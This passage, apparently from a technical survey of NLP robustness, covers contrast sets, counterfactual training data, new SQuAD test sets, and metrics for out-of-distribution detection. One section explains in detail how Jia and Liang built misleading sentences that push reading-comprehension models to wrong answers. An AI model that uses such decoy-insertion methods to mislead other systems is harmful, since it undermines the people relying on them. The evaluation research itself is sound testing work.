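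The table shows their results for IMDb and the five reading-comprehension datasets. The scores are accuracy for IMDb and BoolQ, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for DROP and Quoref, and exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO. Consistency is the percentage of groups in which the model answers every member correctly, including the original.

| Dataset | What it tests | Original test | Rewrites | Consistency |
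|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Typical timing and duration of events | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

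The rewrites could simply be harder than the originals, so the researchers tested themselves on examples their colleagues had edited. On IMDb they scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the rewrites, so difficulty explains little of BERT's 9.6-point drop. On Quoref their score fell by 6.8 points, nearly half the model's drop of 15.1. On ROPES their score fell by 3.0 points, compared with 15.2 for the model.

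They report no human scores for DROP. Some of their DROP edits added a reasoning step to the question, and the model scored highest on these, at 67.5. It scored 53.2 when an edit reversed part of the question's meaning, such as changing "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when an edit changed the order of events. Longer chains of reasoning are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in its score.

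The IMDb contrast sets are experts' rewrites of the same 488 test reviews that the crowdworkers had rewritten. After training on 19,000 original reviews, BERT scored 88.3 on the crowdworkers' versions, about 4 points higher than on the experts' versions, so the score depends partly on who rewrote the reviews.

### How consistency relates to accuracy

Consistency can be much lower than accuracy because a single mistake is enough to fail a whole group. Suppose a test has five pairs and a model answers seven of the ten examples correctly. If it gets two pairs entirely right and one member of each of the others, its consistency is 40%. If it gets three pairs entirely right and one member of a fourth, its consistency is 60%. For groups of k examples and an overall accuracy A, the lowest possible value is

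minimum consistency = 1 − k(1 − A)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. At 90% accuracy, consistency can be as low as 80% for pairs and 50% for groups of five.

The measure also distinguishes between models with equal accuracy. In a two-label task, a model that guesses at random is expected to get half the examples right and have a consistency of 25%. A model that gives the same answer before and after every edit also gets half right, but its consistency is zero.

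For IMDb, the two accuracies imply a minimum consistency of 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0%, almost the same as the reported 77.8%. (The discrepancy could arise if the original score covers a slightly different set of reviews.) BERT therefore hardly ever misclassified both versions of a review. When it failed, it usually gave both versions the same label, which it did for about 22% of the reviews.

A more accurate model will usually be more consistent as well, so Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, compare consistency with what chance would produce at the same accuracy. If a model's a correct answers fall at random among n pairs, its expected consistency is

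a(a − 1) / [2n(2n − 1)]

With 100 pairs, a model that gets 130 of the 200 examples right would have a consistency of about 42% by chance, and one that gets 150 right would have about 56%. If their actual values were 45% and 55%, the weaker model would be above chance and the stronger one slightly below it. Johnson and Marasović report the probability that a random arrangement of the correct answers would give no higher consistency, which is 93.0% for the weaker model and 37.1% for the stronger. The calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

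### Nearby examples and new sources

A model's decision boundary separates the texts to which it gives one label from those to which it gives another. Gardner and colleagues define the correct local boundary around an example x as the set of nearby texts with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures the distance between two texts and ε is a small limit. A contrast set is a sample from this region, usually of texts whose label differs from that of x. In practice the experts used their own judgement to decide which changes were small.

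Rewritten examples stay close to the originals, while moving from IMDb to tweets changes the topic, style and length at once. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Trained on 3,400 original IMDb reviews, Kaushik and colleagues' SVM scored 81.8 on Yelp reviews but only 54.3 on the rewritten IMDb reviews. The opinion words it had learned also worked for restaurant reviews, but it often missed the few edits that reversed a film review's sentiment.

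A low score on a contrast set reveals a faulty decision boundary, but a model can score high and still have one, because editors write only a few of the many possible variants. Two crowdworkers who edited the same IMDb review often made different changes. On average, both had edited 25.5% of the positions that either had edited, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews.

### The dispute over training on rewrites

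Training on rewrites raises accuracy on other rewrites, but text from other sources is a better test of robustness. Kaushik and colleagues ran this test for sentiment, training BERT on 3,400 reviews that were either all originals or half originals and half rewrites. Including rewrites raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Four other types of model also improved on all three, except for one that did slightly worse on Amazon.

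Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that rewrites help by identifying the words that determine the label. When they replaced those words with noise in the original reviews, an SVM's accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they put noise in the remaining words instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp, so the remaining words had helped only on IMDb, as one would expect of shortcuts.

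Results were different for NLI. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and rewritten SNLI pairs and compared it with models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The rewrites gave no advantage on MNLI. Adding them to the 1,700 originals helped, but so did adding the same number of ordinary pairs. Rewriting also produces less varied text, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for rewrites as training data. Huang and colleagues still recommend rewrites for testing.

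Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose an editor turns an entailment about two children eating pizza into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both versions, so it does not predict the label within this pair. But changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. Training on rewrites can therefore teach a model to disregard relevant words that editors happened to leave unchanged, just as it teaches a model to disregard "horror".

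They worked this out for a simple linear model with relevant and irrelevant features. If editors change all the relevant features, the model learns to ignore the irrelevant ones. Let s be the share of the relevant features' squared strength that lies in the features the editors change. When all features have equal variance and the relevant and irrelevant groups are equally strong, adding rewrites increases the error if

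s < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

Their experiments on SNLI showed the same problem. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 rewrites in which editors had only inserted words. The model scored 79.3 on new examples with inserted words. On examples with replaced words, it scored 67.8, while a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs scored 75.2. On edits involving negation, the scores were 55 and 69. Including more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI when the total amount of data was fixed.

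After training on rewrites with all types of edit, BERT scored slightly higher on MNLI than after training on the same number of ordinary pairs (60.2 compared with 59.7). RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored lower with rewrites (70.0 compared with 73.8). Rewrites helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples.

The rewrites also strengthened two familiar shortcuts, because editors often used negation to create contradictions and repeated the premise's words to create entailments. A model trained on rewrites scored 55.7 on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis is negated but does not contradict the premise, compared with 63.3 for one trained on ordinary pairs.

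Joshi and He's account may explain why rewriting works better for sentiment than for NLI. Reversing a long review usually requires changing most of its opinions, so the edits cover much of the relevant language. In NLI, changing a single word can be enough to change the label, and the edit then leaves out everything else that could have changed it.

### Rewrites by language models

Researchers now often use language models to edit examples. Some methods described in *Truth or Twist?* (2025) have a model identify the important words in an SST-2 or SNLI example and then change them. This is cheaper than hiring people, but it can narrow the range of edits even further. *SALAD* (2025), for instance, generates NLI training data only by turning entailments into contradictions and vice versa, which leaves out four of the six possible label changes.

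Models also tend to change more than necessary. One demonstration in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) turns "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost every word that describes the film is new, so it is hard to tell from the pair which change matters.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model revise an example repeatedly until a classifier's prediction changes. After each failed attempt, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that most influenced its prediction. *iFlip* counts a rewrite as valid once the prediction changes, even if the correct label has not, so some rewrites could enter the training data with the wrong label.

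On IMDb, Wang and colleagues' method works nearly as well as human editing. A classifier trained only on originals scored 50.1 on human-written rewrites. Adding human rewrites to its training data raised this to 91.3, and adding rewrites from the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 raised it to as much as 90.9. On SNLI, human rewrites raised accuracy on rewritten hypotheses from 33.9 to 57.0, while the method reached at most 36.9. The SNLI comparison is weak because the classifier trained on originals had barely learned the task, scoring only 40.9 on ordinary pairs.

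*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset. Training on model-written rewrites lowered accuracy on human-written ones in English, but training on rewrites in several languages together raised it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

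## Reading comprehension: SQuAD questions on new kinds of text

SST-2 and IMDb differ in length, authorship and source of labels, so a drop in accuracy from one to the other could have several causes. Reading comprehension offers a more controlled test because researchers repeated the procedure used to build SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset) on newspaper articles, forum posts and product reviews, changing little besides the source of the text.

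### How SQuAD works

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains paragraphs from 536 articles sampled from the 10,000 highest-ranked pages of English Wikipedia. Crowdworkers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions about it and highlighting the answers. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. They wrote 107,785 questions in total. Other workers then gave at least two more answers to each development and test question, since more than one span may be acceptable.

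SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and articles. One is exact match, as in ReCoRD. The other, F1, gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's. Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and a model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so two of the model's four remaining words are correct and precision is 0.5. Recall is 1 because the model's answer contains both reference words. F1 is therefore 2 · 0.5 · 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. If a question has several reference answers, the model gets the highest F1 it scores against any of them.

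Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring one worker's answers against the others'. On the test set, the estimate was 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1. Most disagreements were about optional words, as in the monsoon example, so the estimate reflects where people end an answer more than how well they read.

### Four new test sets

For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets with the original SQuAD code, worker instructions, interface and time limits. They raised workers' pay only to match inflation.

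| Test set | Source of the passages | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | Unused articles from the same list of 10,000 pages, as they stood in mid-2016 | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

They also sampled passages to match SQuAD's distribution of lengths in characters. Newspaper paragraphs are short, so they joined some together. Two small differences remained. The original crowdsourcing platform had closed, and workers now handled at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article.

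They then ran more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard. The leaderboard stores each submission's code and weights, so every model ran exactly as it had for its original score.

### Three reasons for a lower score

A model can score lower on a new test set even if the kind of text has not changed. Research teams had compared models on the same SQuAD test set for years and kept the designs that scored best. Some of those designs may have scored best because they happened to suit those particular questions. Miller and colleagues call this adaptive overfitting.

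Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be their new counterparts. If F is a model's average score, the drop has three parts:

F(S) − F(S′) = [F(S) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(S′)]

- **Adaptivity gap, F(S) − F(D):** the part of the old score that comes from tuning to the old test questions.
- **Distribution gap, F(D) − F(D′):** the effect of changing the kind of text.
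- **Generalization gap, F(D′) − F(S′):** chance variation in which new questions the researchers happened to collect.

(Miller and colleagues write the formula with losses instead of scores, which reverses the signs.)

The generalization gap is small because each new test set has thousands of questions. On the new Wikipedia set, the 95% confidence interval for a model's score is about ±0.6 points. The distribution gap should be close to zero on that set because its passages come from the same list of pages as the old ones, so a large drop would indicate adaptive overfitting. The adaptivity gap depends only on the old test set, so it is the same for every new set. If it is small on Wikipedia, a large drop on Reddit or Amazon must come from the distribution gap.

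### Results for models and people

The models lost an average of 1.5 F1 points on the new Wikipedia set, 3.8 on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The table shows some of the F1 scores. BiDAF is a reading model from 2016, and XLNet is a Transformer from 2019 that was among the best models on the leaderboard.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
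| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 (a variant) | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Models' scores on fresh Wikipedia questions lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against their scores on the old test set. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, later and better models would lose more on the fresh questions, so the new scores would level off as the old ones rose. XLNet lost 2.7 points and BiDAF lost 0.7, which might suggest slight overfitting, but human scores also fell by 2.7 points, and people had not been tuned to the old test set. The new questions or reference answers were probably a little less clear.

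The researchers provided the human baseline themselves. Each practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers, and together they answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. Their average score fell by 0.1 points on the New York Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. With samples of this size, the standard error of each difference is at most about 1.1 points. The drop on Amazon is therefore probably real, but it is only 0.3 points larger than the drop on new Wikipedia articles, so most of it may be unrelated to product reviews.

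XLNet and the human readers had the same score on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews XLNet scored 10.4 points lower than the humans.

XLNet also did unusually badly on the New York Times, where it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match. Other versions of XLNet did not. The much larger loss in exact match suggests that the model often found the right place in the passage but started or ended its answer at the wrong word. Exact match, which exaggerates such errors, fell by an average of 24.8 points across all models on Amazon.

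### Why the human baseline matters

Harder questions or bad reference answers probably don't explain most of the models' 17.4-point drop on Amazon product reviews. Either problem would likely have lowered human scores too, but those fell by only 3 points. Miller and colleagues also checked about 1,800 of the Amazon questions by hand and removed faulty questions and answers, which lowered the models' average score by only 0.09 points.

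Human scores are comparable only if researchers measure them in the same way. *NewsQA* (2016), a paper introducing questions about CNN articles, estimated human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7. The method of Rajpurkar and colleagues gives 90.5, and the estimate in the later study is 95.1. This 14-point range is almost as large as the models' average drop on Amazon. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people follow the same procedure on every test set.

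Using the same procedure also keeps the labelling convention fixed. Workers with different instructions might highlight "in 1932" where SQuAD's workers would highlight "1932", and a model that followed SQuAD's convention would then lose points. The convention may still vary slightly with the text, for example because Amazon reviews have more adjective answers, and it may be less obvious where these should end.

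Miller and colleagues tested whether a different mix of questions could explain the drops. They measured each model's score on each type of answer in SQuAD, then weighted these scores by how common each type was in the new set. In their example, a model scores 100 on one type and 75 on another, so its average falls from 87.5 to 82.5 when the harder type rises from 50% to 70% of the questions. On Reddit, this calculation predicted a drop of only 2 to 3 points, while the actual drop was 14.0. A similar calculation based on differences in sentence structure between question and passage predicted a drop of 1.9 points, and one based on the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none.

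These categories may miss what makes informal text hard for a model, since none directly covers slang, missing punctuation or writers who assume readers know the product. The new test sets also come without training data, so nobody can calculate the target drop. A model trained on questions about Amazon reviews might still score well below 92 on new questions of the same kind. The human baseline shows that the questions are answerable, but not how much of the drop would disappear with suitable training.

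### Does the gap close as models improve?

Scores on SQuAD and scores on text from new sources were also nearly linearly related. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on the Amazon test set, so the drop from SQuAD to Amazon was smaller for the stronger model, at 11.9 points for BERT Large compared with 21.0 for BiDAF. Improving models on SQuAD alone seems to make them more robust as well.

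But part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect. A model that scores 90 on SQuAD can gain at most 10 more points there, while it has more room to improve on Amazon. Miller and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100. The line fits better on that scale, and its slope is 0.95. By this measure, better models did not close the gap, because they improved on both kinds of text at nearly the same rate.

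### Tests that change many things at once

Before the new SQuAD sets, the largest comparison of this kind was a competition described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019). The organisers converted 18 question-answering datasets to SQuAD's format. Ten teams trained models on six of them, including SQuAD, and the organisers tested the models on the other twelve. The teams could see sample questions from six of those twelve but did not know what the other six were.

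The datasets differ in both their text and how their questions were written. The passages include science abstracts, film plots, school textbooks and lecture transcripts. Some question writers could see the passage, while others wrote trivia questions that were later matched with web pages. Fisch and colleagues converted multiple-choice exams to span selection by deleting the wrong options, and they note that this can leave a question with more than one correct answer.

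The best system, from Baidu, averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve test datasets, compared with 61.8 for a BERT Large baseline. But its scores on individual datasets ranged from 53.5 on English exams for Chinese high-school students to 89.0 on questions generated from templates. Without human scores collected the same way on every dataset, it is hard to tell how much of this range reflects robustness. Miller and colleagues make the same criticism and note that human performance on SQuAD and NewsQA differs by about 10 points.

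One of the competition's experiments comes close to measuring a target drop. The BERT baseline averaged 76.3 on the datasets it was trained on and 57.4 on the six test datasets with sample questions, a source drop of 18.9 points. Fisch and colleagues then fine-tuned it further on the sample questions from each test dataset, usually about 1,500, and its average rose by only 4.6 points. With so few examples, 4.6 points probably understates the true target drop. The Baidu system, which had not trained on any of these datasets, still did better than the fine-tuned baseline on five of the six.

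Miller and colleagues also ran models from the competition on their own test sets. The best of these, Apple's Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, and higher than its SQuAD score would predict. Training on more varied questions can therefore recover some of the loss, which is further evidence that difficulty does not explain all of it. But many other competition models trained on the same six datasets were hardly more robust than models trained only on SQuAD.

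### Effective robustness

Since models with better SQuAD scores usually do better everywhere, a high OOD score may only mean that a model is good at question answering in general. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, therefore measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's OOD score exceeds what its ID score predicts:

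effective robustness = OOD score − β(ID score)

Here β is the trend line for ordinary fine-tuned models. Suppose fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD average 60 on other datasets. A model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 66 on the others then has an effective robustness of 6 points. Liu and colleagues used the same idea when they compared BERT models with equal SST-2 accuracy.

Awadalla and colleagues tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets. SQuAD was the in-distribution dataset. The other 15 were the four new SQuAD sets and eleven datasets from the 2019 competition.

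| Kind of model | Effective robustness |
|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned to select a span, of any architecture or size | About zero, since these models define the trend |
| Fine-tuned by changing only a small share of the weights | No clear gain |
| Fine-tuned with RXF or FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness | No clear gain |
| Fine-tuned on a few examples to select a span | About zero |
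| Fine-tuned on a few examples to write the answer in response to a prompt | Positive |
| Given a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning | Positive |
| Given only the passage and question | Positive |

The models that did best by this measure had learned little or nothing from SQuAD. For GPT models fine-tuned with a prompt, raising the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. A model that has not been trained on SQuAD examples is not specialised for SQuAD, so its scores on SQuAD and the other datasets should be closer together. Its effective robustness may reflect this lack of specialisation more than a greater ability to handle unfamiliar text.

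Positive effective robustness also does not imply a higher OOD score. The best fine-tuned model on SQuAD scored more than 10 points higher there than the best model with examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Calderon and colleagues later found, however, that across seven tasks, large language models given a few examples often beat fine-tuned models outside the training domain.

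Effective robustness removes the effect of test difficulty from comparisons between models, because every model is evaluated on the same two test sets. It cannot explain the position of the trend line itself. If the whole trend is 20 points below the SQuAD scores, harder questions or different answer conventions could still account for the gap.

Results on some of the 15 datasets differed from the average. All the models did nearly as well on the new Wikipedia set as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results, most prompted models had no advantage, and only two large ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B, stayed above the trend.

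### A 2026 study with unanswerable questions

Researchers still test SQuAD-trained models on unrelated datasets. Kannangara and Dutta trained small student models on SQuAD v2, a later version that adds questions with no answer in the passage, and tested them on NewsQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The table shows the models' F1 scores with standard distillation and with Kannangara and Dutta's method of weighted paraphrases.

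| Student and training method | SQuAD v2 | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, standard | 70.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| DeBERTa, weighted paraphrases | 51.4 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, standard | 75.5 | 16.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, weighted paraphrases | 48.8 | 20.3 | 57.3 |

After standard distillation, DeBERTa did better on NewsQA than on Natural Questions, while Qwen did much worse. Which dataset is harder therefore depends on the model, so a single drop from the source score would be weak evidence about the shift itself.

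The paraphrases raised DeBERTa's score on Natural Questions by almost 24 points and lowered its score on SQuAD v2 by 19. Kannangara and Dutta attribute the gains to weaker reliance on shortcuts, and the loss to paraphrases that moved the training data away from SQuAD's style. Another possible cause is a change in how often the models abstain. A student that learned from SQuAD v2 to answer "unanswerable" too readily would lose points on tests where most questions have an answer. Training that made it abstain less would raise its scores on those tests and lower its score on SQuAD v2, which matches these results. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions could show whether abstention explains the changes.

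### Distracting sentences

All these tests use questions that people wrote about existing text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) instead added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages. The answer to one question, about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, is John Elway. When they appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, a BiDAF model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

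A program drafts these sentences by replacing some of the question's words with antonyms or related names, picking a false answer of the right type, and combining the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. This gives up to five sentences for each question. The main test, AddSent, uses whichever sentence leads to each model's worst answer, while a milder version, AddOneSent, uses one chosen at random.

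On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but this overstates how much the added sentences confused people, because choosing the worst of five results also picks up ordinary slips. Only 27% of the new human errors were answers from the added sentence. On AddOneSent, which gives a fairer comparison, human F1 fell by 3.4 points, while the models' average, calculated from their individual scores, fell by 28.8.

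The errors suggest that the models were matching words. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers from the added sentence. Models stayed correct more often when the question repeated part of the passage word for word. The question shared a four-word sequence with the passage in 41.5% of the cases where the strongest BiDAF system stayed correct and in 21.0% of the cases where it failed.

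Training on similar sentences raised a BiDAF model's score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar names, much as BERT learned to reject certain HANS templates.

### The dispute over realism

Critics doubt that such tests predict failures in practice, because people don't write about invented events like "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Calderon and colleagues argue that challenge sets are useful for diagnosis but overestimate how severe the problem is under natural shifts. Jia and Liang defend their approach by arguing that an average over ordinary questions is too lenient, because superficial cues give the right answer to most of them.

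Miller and colleagues also ran their leaderboard models on AddSent. SQuAD scores explained 73% of the variance in AddSent scores, compared with 89% to 99% for the four natural test sets. Models with similar SQuAD scores therefore differ more in how they handle distracting sentences than in how they handle newspapers or reviews. AddSent adds information that SQuAD lacks, but a model's rank on AddSent is a weaker guide to its rank on real text than its SQuAD rank is.

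The 28.8-point drop on AddOneSent is good evidence that 2017 models relied on word matching, because human scores fell so little. The drop is a poor measure of how often those models would fail in use, since that depends on how often real passages contain a similar decoy. A page comparing two quarterbacks might contain several, while a short product review might have none.

### Passages changed by real edits

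Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested more realistic changes by replacing SQuAD passages with revised versions from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept an original question only if all its reference answers still appeared in the revised passage.

These edits did little harm to fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa. On the original version of SQuAD, none of the sixteen models lost more than 1% of its F1 score. Wu and colleagues then built harder sets from questions that the older models had answered correctly before an edit and wrongly after it. On the set of 234 questions from the original SQuAD, they counted a language model's response as correct if it contained a reference answer. After the edits, accuracy on this set fell from 93.2% to 85.9% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from 92.3% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from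 87.6% to 73.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-4o was not used to choose the questions, so the result shows that it shares some of the older models' weaknesses. The result does not measure GPT-4o's accuracy on typical edits, because the selection kept the edits most likely to cause errors. Some edits may also have made the question unanswerable. In a sample of 210 edits that had misled older models on SQuAD v2, human checkers judged 86% of the examples valid. If the harder set contains a similar share of invalid examples, they could account for all of GPT-4o's 7.3-point loss.

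Wu and colleagues also applied ordinary, unselected edits to other datasets and tested thirteen language models. The average score fell by about 4% on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and by 22% on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic. DROP may be especially vulnerable to faulty examples, because an editor who corrects one figure in a passage can change the right answer to a subtraction question even though the old answer still appears elsewhere in the text.

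## Detecting foreign text: SST-2 classifiers given Multi30K, SNLI and RTE

In the detection half of their 2020 benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues gave SST-2 classifiers text from five datasets made for other tasks. With SNLI and RTE, they tested only whether the classifier was less confident about the joined sentence pair than about a film review, regardless of whether the premise entailed the hypothesis.

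The average lengths in the table come from *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023). SST-2's sentences average 19 words.

| Dataset | Text | Original purpose | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K | Image captions | Translation of captions | 13 |
| SNLI | Image captions with invented hypotheses | NLI | 21 |
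| WMT16 | English news sentences | Translation of news | 22 |
| RTE | Sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia | NLI | 48 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Internet discussion posts on topics such as motorcycles and space | Sorting posts by topic | 289 |

Desmond Elliott and colleagues released Multi30K in 2016 for research on describing images in more than one language. It pairs English captions with German ones.

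### Scoring a detector

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the raw scores are 2 for positive and 0 for negative, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The larger probability is the maximum-softmax score, or the classifier's confidence. With two labels, this score cannot fall below 0.5. A detector flags a text as foreign when the score is below a threshold.

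Hendrycks and colleagues reported two measures:

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random foreign text gets a lower confidence than a random film review. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing gives 50%.
- **FAR95** (false alarm rate at 95% recall) is the share of film reviews that the detector flags when its threshold is just high enough to catch 95% of the foreign texts. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

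Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70 on four film reviews. On 20 captions, its confidence is 0.60 for sixteen, 0.80 for three and 0.98 for one. AUROC is the share of the 80 review-caption pairs in which the review has the higher confidence. The sixteen captions at 0.60 are below all four reviews, which gives 64 such pairs. The three at 0.80 are below three reviews each, which adds 9, and the one at 0.98 is below one review, which adds 1. AUROC is therefore 74/80, or 92.5%. To catch 19 of the 20 captions, the detector has to flag everything up to 0.80. That includes one of the four reviews, the one at 0.70, so FAR95 is 25%.

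If one caption's score rises from 0.80 to 0.98, AUROC falls only slightly, to 72/80, or 90%. But to catch 19 captions, the detector must now flag everything scoring up to 0.98, including three of the four reviews, so FAR95 rises from 25% to 75%. FAR95 changes more because it depends heavily on the few foreign texts whose scores are most like those of reviews, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs.

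### The 2020 results

The table shows AUROC followed by FAR95 for four of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

| Foreign text | Bag of words | ConvNet, GloVe | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K | 77 / 61 | 73 / 63 | 93 / 22 | 89 / 61 |
| SNLI | 56 / 81 | 74 / 63 | 92 / 28 | 92 / 29 |
| WMT16 | 58 / 100 | 74 / 63 | 85 / 48 | 83 / 65 |
| RTE | 63 / 100 | 77 / 56 | 89 / 32 | 90 / 36 |
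| 20 Newsgroups | 17 / 100 | 64 / 71 | 83 / 35 | 90 / 22 |
| Mean | 54.2 / 88.4 | 72.5 / 63.1 | 88.1 / 33.0 | 88.7 / 43.0 |

The pretrained Transformers detect foreign text clearly better than the older models do, but a system that used BERT Base to catch 95% of it would still reject a third of film reviews. The bag-of-words model does worse than guessing on newsgroup posts. Its AUROC of 17 means it is usually more confident about a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about a film review.

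RoBERTa is slightly better than BERT Base by mean AUROC but 10 points worse by mean FAR95. Multi30K accounts for nearly 8 of those 10 points. RoBERTa assigns low confidence to most Multi30K captions, but its confidence on the top 5% is higher than on 61% of film reviews, compared with 22% for BERT Base. The two metrics also disagree for the bag-of-words model on RTE, where its AUROC of 63 is better than chance but it cannot catch 95% of the texts without flagging practically every review.

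The five datasets are not independent tests. Multi30K's captions come mainly from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and Bowman and colleagues took SNLI's premises from the same collection. For seven of the eleven models with published scores, FAR95 on Multi30K and SNLI differs by 6 points or less. A mean over the five datasets therefore gives extra weight to descriptions of photographs. The two datasets are not interchangeable, though, since RoBERTa's FAR95 is 61 on Multi30K and 29 on SNLI.

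### Two definitions of FAR95

Later papers often reverse FAR95. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of film reviews, then report the share of foreign texts it also accepts. "Miss rate" is a clearer name for this version. In the example with four reviews, the detector has to accept all four, so its threshold is 0.70 and it also accepts four of the 20 captions, a miss rate of 20%. Moving one caption to 0.98 doesn't change the miss rate, although it triples the original FAR95.

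The difference is large in practice. Zhou and colleagues reran the maximum-softmax method with RoBERTa Large and got a mean AUROC of 88.9, almost the same as in 2020. But their "FAR95" was 61.3, up from 43.0. Their foreign datasets were slightly different, but the change of definition probably explains most of the gap. The miss rate also better matches how a company would set up a detector, because the company can choose a threshold using its own film reviews without knowing what foreign text will arrive.

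### Measuring distance instead of confidence

Confidence is a poor warning sign if a classifier can be sure of itself on text unlike anything in its training data. An alternative is to measure how far a text lies from the training data. The classifier represents each text as a list of numbers, h, just before it computes the label scores. For each label c, a detector calculates the average μ_c of the training texts with that label. It then takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

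distance(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

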